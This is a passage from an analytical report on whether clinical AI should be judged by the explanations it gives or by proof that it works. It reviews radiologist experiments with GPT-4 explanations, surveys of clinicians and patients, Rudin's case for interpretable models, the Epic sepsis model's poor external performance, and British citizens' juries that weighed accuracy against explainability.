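The strongest recent evidence in favor of explanations comes from a study of written ones. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed in their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. One group worked without AI, and three groups saw advice from GPT-4 with its mistakes left in. Newer language models far surpass GPT-4.

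| Advice the radiologists saw | Model's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked and briefly justified | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
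| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning also beat the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as without it (last column), which gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The comparison is rough because some of the wrong cases differed between groups, but the benefit probably came mostly from cases in which the model was right.

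Part of the benefit also came from the model, which was more accurate when the researchers told it to reason step by step. When they compared only cases in which the model was either right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step group reached 94% and the bare-diagnosis group about 90%, and the explanation had no significant effect. This comparison is strict because it leaves out the cases in which the format changed whether the model was right.

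Radiologists who saw the ranked list followed a wrong first choice 80% of the time when its explanation was also wrong, and 63% of the time when the explanation was correct. This is a surprisingly poor result, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, and the FDA's 2022 guidance favored software that offered a list of options. The radiologists may have felt that the software had already accounted for the alternatives. On this evidence, the FDA's newer policy of tolerating some single recommendations seems less risky than it might appear.

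Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, compared four ways of presenting a conversational AI's reasoning: a decision tree, a flowchart, a table and highlighted text. Twenty-two clinicians each diagnosed 40 lung cases, choosing from three options. The format had no significant effect on accuracy. Participants trusted and preferred highlighted text the most, while decision trees took the least mental effort and flowcharts took the longest. The AI's reliability affected accuracy slightly, from 95.5% with the less reliable version to 97.5% with the more reliable one. Every participant saw explanations in every case, so the experiment does not show whether explanations are better than none. Accuracy was also so high that no format could have improved it much.

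### When explanations helped

The favorable results mostly come from experiments in which the advice was right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but the experiment included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. An explanation that persuaded everyone to follow the advice would have done well in that test, but it could do harm in a clinic where the software is sometimes wrong.

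The value of an explanation also depends on the clinician's expertise. In experiments with chest X-rays, doctors in internal and emergency medicine benefited when correct advice came with marks on the image. They knew enough to recognize an abnormality once they saw it, but might have missed it on their own. Radiologists need this help less. However, non-specialists and junior trainees are also more likely to agree with wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, so the staff who gain most from an explanation may also be the ones it misleads most easily.

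Heat maps and written reasoning probably differ in their effects partly because of what they contain. A heat map shows which parts of the scan influenced the model's output. A written explanation makes claims that a radiologist can check against the scan, such as "the mass has a smooth border and does not take up contrast dye", but this helps only if the radiologist takes the time to check them. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for how long radiologists took and how much text they read and wrote, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over no AI fell from 12.2 points to 4.6. A nurse who gets several alerts in an hour may benefit less from a 190-word explanation than a radiologist in an online experiment.

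Some of the most promising evidence concerns information about a model's past performance rather than explanations of how it works. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports a controlled study in which 272 participants received an AI's advice with one of five descriptions of its performance. Stating the system's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing how it had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. The participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the system any better.

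For the sepsis score, such a message might be "In the last 50 patients on drugs that slow the heart, this score was wrong 20 times." This is validation evidence selected for one patient, and a vendor with records of enough similar patients could provide it for any model. The vendor might not have enough records for patients with a rare condition, and would then have to say in the message that nobody knows how well the score works for them.

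### What clinicians say they want

Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% thought it important for AI to explain its diagnosis. The physicians gave the best ratings to a box drawn around the abnormality together with a written report. However, 50% trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. If a vendor reported only the ratings, readers would not learn about this misplaced trust.

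Clinicians' ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to how much it affects their decisions. In a 2023 experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, intensive-care doctors chose drug and fluid doses using real patient records. Some of the AI's recommendations came with a list of the most important inputs. These lists did not make the recommendations more influential, and doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations changed their prescriptions.

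It is less clear whether clinicians value validation evidence above explanations. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six health professionals and surveyed 41. The professionals ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in trusting a system, but they consistently asked for explanations to help them in their work.

A larger study suggests otherwise. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 scenarios that varied in eight respects. Explainability (0.63) raised trust about six times as much as stated accuracy (0.10) did. A familiar interface (0.71) and agreement among colleagues (0.64) had slightly larger effects than explainability.

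The two results are compatible if what people say they value differs from what sways them in a particular case. An accuracy figure on a screen also differs from clinical validation, since a professional may doubt the vendor's number but accept a trial at a hospital like their own. The Spanish result should worry regulators more, because a familiar interface is no evidence that the advice is right.

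Interviews give a better idea of when clinicians would use an explanation. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalyzed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasized technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on the output in their normal work. The clinicians also reported little legal or organizational support for dealing with the software's errors.

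In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician said they would look for an explanation if the software's risk rating differed from their own impression. If the two agreed, the clinician said, "I don't know that I would click to have a better explanation." This approach saves time, but it can miss errors that the clinician and the model share. It also works only if the clinician forms an impression before seeing the rating.

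Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, found that clinicians could accept differing explanations for an alert as long as these were consistent with their own reasoning. Matching explanations to clinicians' reasoning is a sensible way to win acceptance, but it has a serious weakness as a way to find errors. The asthma rule in the 1990s pneumonia project was worth finding because it contradicted medical reasoning. Designers who choose the explanations that clinicians find most agreeable may hide a similar rule.

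### What patients want

Patients and physicians appear to want somewhat different explanations. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a November 2026 study that presented clinical scenarios to physicians and to patient proxies (people who answered for patients). A causal explanation of the sepsis alert might be that an infection has raised the lactate. A mechanistic one would be that the infection reduced blood flow to the tissues, which raised the lactate. A counterfactual one would be that a normal lactate would not have triggered the alert.

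Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the patient proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. A counterfactual can be enough under the GDPR, but patients could be satisfied with one that doesn't help them find a mistake. The proofs by Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals often wouldn't help with this. Causal and mechanistic explanations are also difficult to get from a risk score, because it learns which measurements accompany sepsis, not what causes them.

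In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) warns that even well-meant explanations may not reach patients in a form they can use, partly because literacy varies. In *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, Menon, Omar and colleagues compare explaining AI to patients with informed consent, which doctors adapt to each patient. They add that explanations can be worth giving even if they do not improve decisions, because they recognize the patient's dignity. This is a good reason to explain a sepsis alert to a recovering patient, but it does not help justify an exemption from safety review.

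Many patients rely on the doctor to catch the software's mistakes. *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll which found that patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than providers assumed, but their comfort depended on human oversight.

### What this means for rules that rely on human review

Human review catches many of a model's errors, but not all of them. The radiologists in Spitzer's experiment rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, which is far better than letting the software decide. Doctors on a ward can also examine the patient again or repeat the blood test, which participants in an online experiment can't. But they have less time, and if a product is nearly always right, they get little practice at noticing when it is wrong.

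The FDA exemption, the AI Act and the GDPR mostly regulate whether a person can review the advice, and they do not require anyone to measure how often reviewers catch an error. A doctor's meaningful involvement usually removes the GDPR right to an explanation, so a patient whose doctor follows a wrong score may get neither an effective check nor an account of what went wrong.

Regulators or hospitals could test clinicians' review directly. Before switching on the sepsis score, a hospital could have some of its nurses and doctors work through simulated patients with a mix of right and wrong alerts, and count how many of the wrong ones they rejected. Menon and colleagues warn that any rule on explanations may lead to bare-minimum compliance, and advise policymakers to ask for evidence. Unlike a satisfaction survey, a rejection rate would be such evidence.

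Small tests can detect only large problems. Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 clinicians and still could not tell whether explanations had recovered none of the lost accuracy or seven points of it. A hospital that tested 20 nurses could not tell which of two similar charts worked better, but it would probably notice if most of the nurses gave antibiotics to a simulated patient with normal lactate.

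Hospitals could also ask clinicians to record their own judgment before they see the software's. This would reveal any disagreement, and disagreement prompted the HIV clinician to look for an explanation. The approach is practical for a radiologist with a list of scans, but it does not suit a sepsis alert, which is meant to draw attention to a patient nobody was assessing. It also does not help a patient with sepsis whose score never triggers an alert, because the nurse has no advice to review.

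## Should medicine require interpretable models or proof that they work?

Medicine should require proof that a model works, whether or not anyone can understand how it works. It is less clear whether proof is enough. The case for also requiring interpretability is good for risk scores built from a few measurements, where interpretable models seem to be almost as accurate as others, and weaker for software that reads scans. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of 34 publications, found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

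### Treatments that nobody can explain

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument for putting reliability first. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, although its mechanism remains uncertain. In both cases they had good evidence that the drug helped.

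London adds that doctors have harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Trials later showed that they were wrong. London therefore thinks that a general preference for simple models over more accurate ones would cause more deaths.

London also interprets the asthma rule in the 1990s pneumonia project differently from the researchers who found it. He argues that the model correctly predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die under usual care, and would have become dangerous only if a hospital had used it for a different purpose, such as deciding who could safely stay at home. London concludes that developers should test a model for the exact decision it will support and that hospitals should use it only for that decision.

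This explains the mistake well, but the researchers noticed it because they could read the rule. More testing on the same records would not have exposed it, since the patients with asthma in those records had also received intensive care. A trial in new patients might have exposed it, but some of them could have died first.

The 2025 review extends London's argument to other parts of medicine. It cites estimates that as many as two in three patients have a symptom for which doctors give no biomedical explanation, and that about half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone. Doctors still use guidelines as one consideration among several, and the review suggests they could treat a black box the same way. However, a doctor who doubts a guideline can usually look up the reasons and evidence behind it, which isn't possible for the output of several hundred decision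 trees.

### Where the drug analogy fails

A model's accuracy can change with a hospital's equipment, patients and record-keeping, whereas a lithium tablet contains the same substance in any hospital. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) describes a model from Mount Sinai hospital that identified high-risk patients from X-rays very well there but badly elsewhere. It had learned to recognize the X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used for patients in intensive care.

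A widely used sepsis model from Epic, a large American vendor of health-record software, had a similar problem. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, it scored 0.63. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

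Epic's model was a weighted formula, much simpler than a neural network, but its details were proprietary. A simple structure does not guarantee that a model will work in a new hospital. Publishing the formula might have helped hospitals spot unsuitable inputs, but they would still have needed to test the model locally to learn how many cases it missed.

Many clinical AI products lack the validation evidence that doctors are supposed to trust. Although Babic, Gerke and colleagues want regulators to rely on evidence rather than explanations, they acknowledge in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that most AI devices reach the American market without the large trials that drug makers usually have to run. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that fewer than 4% of machine-learning studies in leading medical informatics journals tested the model on outside data.

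London would respond by demanding more evidence. Developers should test each model on data from several settings and compare it with usual care in prospective trials, and someone should keep checking its accuracy afterwards. This answers the objection in principle, but it makes validation a continuing expense rather than a one-time requirement before sale.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, doubt that trials are enough. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from ordinary patients. Explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before testing it on anyone. Cinà and colleagues also point out that medicine does not treat every tool like a drug. For example, only trained specialists may operate radiography machines, because the operator has to know how the machine can fail.

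A hospital can ask for both thorough testing and explainability when both are available, so some writers call the choice between them a false dichotomy. But the hospital still has to choose if the interpretable model misses more patients than a less interpretable one.

### Replacing the black box

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of adding explanations to black boxes. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the model perfectly, because if it did, the explanation could replace the model. If an explanation matches the model for 90% of patients, a doctor cannot tell whether a given patient is among the other 10%.

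Interpretable models also make it easier for clinicians to account for information the model leaves out. A nurse who can read the sepsis points table sees that it does not include a patient's infected surgical wound and can consider the wound separately. If the score comes from a black box that uses hundreds of chart entries, the nurse cannot tell whether the wound has already raised it.

Rudin proposes two policies. The stronger would forbid black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. Under the weaker policy, the vendor of the sepsis score might have to disclose that the averaged trees catch 80 of every 100 cases and the best points table catches 77. The hospital could then decide whether catching three more cases in every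 100 justifies using a model that nobody can follow.

The weaker proposal is more practical because a regulator would not have to decide whether two models perform equally well before allowing a sale. But a vendor that wanted to sell the trees would have little reason to build a good points table for comparison, so an independent reviewer would need to check its work.

Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can take more computing, time and medical expertise to build. They are also less profitable, because a hospital doesn't need to keep paying for a formula it can copy. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public.

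### What interpretability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability always reduces accuracy, particularly for structured data such as laboratory results and vital signs. Clinical comparisons mostly support this. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, the kind of formula used for the sepsis score. Machine learning had no average advantage in the comparisons with a low risk of bias and did better only in those with a high risk. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke-prediction model that matched the most accurate machine-learning algorithm and was as easy to interpret as the scores doctors already use. The pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built from readable curves was also about as accurate as a random forest.

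These comparisons are several years old. They do not show how a points table would perform against a current model that also uses the patient's notes and scans, so a vendor should repeat the comparison for each product.

Amann and colleagues take the opposite view, that traditional interpretable methods perform worse than neural networks for many uses. The two sides may have different uses in mind. Rudin accepts that neural networks greatly improved image recognition, but thinks developers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy. Babic and colleagues expect interpretable models to lose the most accuracy on scans and genetic sequences, and little or none when the input is a few entries from a medical record.

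The 2025 review argues mathematically that explainability can never improve accuracy. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model can at most equal the best model overall. This is correct, but vendors sell the best model they have found with limited data, which may be far from the best possible one. The review accepts that a particular explainable model can outperform a particular black box, which is the comparison a hospital makes when it buys software.

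Interpretability can also help developers find a better model. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where different algorithms varied in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the results, correcting the data and training again.

A less accurate model could lead to better care if clinicians corrected more of its errors. Experiments with clinicians give little reason to assume they would, so a vendor who makes this argument should have to show better care in a trial.

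### Explanations as false comfort

Babic and colleagues oppose a rule that would require post-hoc explanations for black boxes, though they do not object to interpretable models. They say post-hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", the false impression that the user knows how the model works. They add that these explanations can hinder an investigation after a mistake, because they only approximate the calculation that caused it. The rule might also push developers towards models that are easy to approximate, even if they are less accurate.

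They want regulators to test how well a device performs when its intended users operate it, with clinical trials for at least some higher-risk products. They also suggest letting people try different inputs. A nurse could change a lactate value from 4.2 to 2 and see the new risk, calculated by the model itself rather than by an approximation of it.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) similarly argue that current methods are unlikely to create trust, provide transparency or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. But they do not dismiss the methods altogether, and *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit systems for flaws and biases. Amann and colleagues agree that developers can use them this way, for example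 to discover that a model relies on the type of X-ray machine. The disagreement is therefore mainly about showing explanations to doctors and patients.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the criticism applies better to images than to medical records. If software highlights a kidney on a scan, the doctor cannot know whether the model recognized the kidney or something else in the same place. If it lists the patient's glucose and weight as reasons for its output, the doctor knows what both mean and may notice that one makes no sense. This is a fair defense of explanations for the sepsis score, provided somebody has checked that the explanations match the model.

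### Consent, objections and responsibility

Amann and colleagues argue that leaving out explainability threatens core values of medical ethics, including patients' autonomy. They distinguish a general account of how a system reaches its conclusions from an account of which features mattered for one prediction. Doctors have only the general kind for a laboratory test. They know which chemical reactions produce the results but cannot explain an individual result. Amann and colleagues think a general account may be enough for some uses of AI, while other uses will need both.

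They say that for informed consent, doctors should at least be able to explain what the software takes as input, what it produces and how it learned from examples. A doctor could explain all of this about the averaged trees, so the argument about consent supports disclosure more than it supports interpretable models.

*Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings* goes further and treats explainability as essential to every medical procedure, because every procedure involves consent. The best reply comes from the opponents quoted in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, who say that consent has always concerned a treatment's risks and benefits rather than its mechanism. A sepsis patient deciding about antibiotics needs to know how likely an infection is and what side effects the drug may have, and would not be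 helped by knowing how much each decision tree contributed to the prediction.

Reasons matter more when a patient wants to object to a decision. The 2025 review accepts this and rejects black boxes that make decisions on their own. It argues that if a clinician decides, the patient can question the clinician. But this assumes that the clinician formed their own judgment, and a nurse who follows every alert may have no reason to offer except the alert. Explanations of the model may not help the patient much either, since many cannot show that a particular decision was wrong.

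Amann and colleagues cite an argument that doctors may one day have to use certain AI tools to avoid malpractice claims. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, suggest that if AI becomes more reliable than doctors, doctors will have at least an initial obligation to follow it, even when nobody can understand its calculations. In response, the review argues that the law judges whether a doctor's decision process was reasonable, so doctors can treat the software's output as one opinion and remain free to reject it. This argument is more convincing while the software makes frequent mistakes. A doctor would need a good reason to overrule a model that was nearly always right, and would find it hard to identify the model's error without knowing how it reached its result.

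Some writers think the need for explanations depends on the circumstances. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) reports arguments that the need rises with the stakes and the degree of automation, and that a lack of alternatives can outweigh it. For example, a district with no eye specialist might reasonably accept a screening tool that doesn't explain its results. But the district would also have nobody to notice if the tool stopped working properly, so it would need especially good monitoring.

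Babic and colleagues make an exception to their position for scarce resources. If software decides which patients with kidney damage get one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they want an interpretable model even if it is less accurate. Patients who miss out should be able to see that the hospital followed a fair procedure set in advance.

### The citizens' juries

Members of the British public made the opposite choice in a similar case. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) reports on two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England in age, sex, ethnicity, education and employment. Over five days, they questioned expert witnesses and discussed four uses of AI: diagnosing a stroke, matching donated kidneys to patients, selecting job applicants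 and deciding how to deal with people accused of crimes.

For each use, the jurors chose between three imaginary systems. System A provided full explanations of its decisions but was less accurate than a human expert. System B, a random forest, was as accurate as an expert and could show which factors affected its decisions but not how. System C, a deep-learning model, was more accurate than an expert but provided almost no explanation.

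| Use | Votes for A (full explanation) | Votes for B (partial explanation) | Votes for C (most accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors mostly wanted to save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. One compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came up. In the criminal justice cases, jurors wanted explanations so that offenders could learn from a decision and people could challenge bias.

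Many jurors considered the most accurate kidney system the fairest, whereas Babic and colleagues associate fairness with a procedure people can see. But one juror worried that the data would favor people who were already healthier, since hospitals have few transplant results for sicker patients. An accurate model could reproduce that pattern, and its overall accuracy would not reveal it.

Some patients may still want explanations despite these votes. A third of the jurors thought it fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation of a kidney decision, but almost all of them chose System C when they had to give something up. The witnesses may also have influenced the result. Those in the medical cases included people close to the patients' side, such as someone waiting for a kidney, while those in the other cases were recruiters and criminal justice experts. The researchers also built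 the trade-off into the question. If a points table had been as accurate as the trees, the jurors would have had no reason to choose the trees.

Later research is mixed. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* describes experiments in which people used a slider to trade interpretability against accuracy, and the result stated in its title is close to that of the juries. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* describes a 2023 Australian citizens' jury that considered the broader question of when health systems should use AI to detect disease, so it did not repeat the British test.

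Hospital patients gave the opposite answer in a much larger survey. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Of those who answered the question, 70.2% preferred AI with "a high degree of accuracy" and a comprehensible decision path, while 29.8% preferred higher accuracy without one. In a smaller survey of dermatology patients, cited in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, explainability also carried more weight (26.6%) than diagnostic accuracy (20.6%).

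The wording probably explains much of the difference. Patients in the international survey could choose explainable AI and still expect high accuracy, because the question did not say how many more errors explainable AI would make. The jurors knew the fully explained system was worse than a human expert. They also had five days to consider the choice, while the patients filled in a form, often in a waiting room. The juries are therefore better evidence of what people would choose if explanations greatly reduced accuracy, and the survey is better evidence of what they want when the loss of accuracy is small or unclear.

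### Doctors and their organizations

Doctors show a similar preference when they aren't asked to give anything up. In a survey that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but the question did not mention a loss of accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German anesthesiologists and internists, found that more than 70% fully agreed that they wanted to understand and retrace an algorithm's steps. Taken literally, that answer calls for interpretable models, although the survey was about software for ethical decisions rather than diagnosis.

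Professional bodies ask for a mix of disclosure, human control and evidence. The World Medical Association has used the term "augmented intelligence" since 2019 to emphasize that software should assist physicians. Also in 2019, European and North American radiology societies jointly called for AI that is appropriately transparent and highly dependable, and for humans to remain responsible for it. The German paper notes that radiological associations mostly justify explicability as a way to protect patients from the software's errors. On that reasoning, an explanation that doesn't help radiologists find errors has little value.

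The UK's advisory commission emphasizes evidence. The foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (September 2026) states that any technology must prove its worth, with evidence of its benefits, safety and wider consequences. The commission also heard that patients and the public want human oversight and clear accountability.

In a June 2025 policy, the American Medical Association called for clinical AI tools to come with both data on safety and efficacy and explanations of their output that physicians can interpret and act on. The association also said that explainability is no substitute for other proof of safety and efficacy, such as randomized trials, and that protecting intellectual property should not outweigh the need for explanations. The policy does not limit doctors to interpretable models, so a black-box model with a usable explanation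 could qualify.

The association also wants an independent body, such as a regulator or medical society, to judge whether a tool is explainable, instead of accepting the developer's word. That body would have to decide how closely an explanation must match the model, a standard that neither the FDA nor the EU has set.
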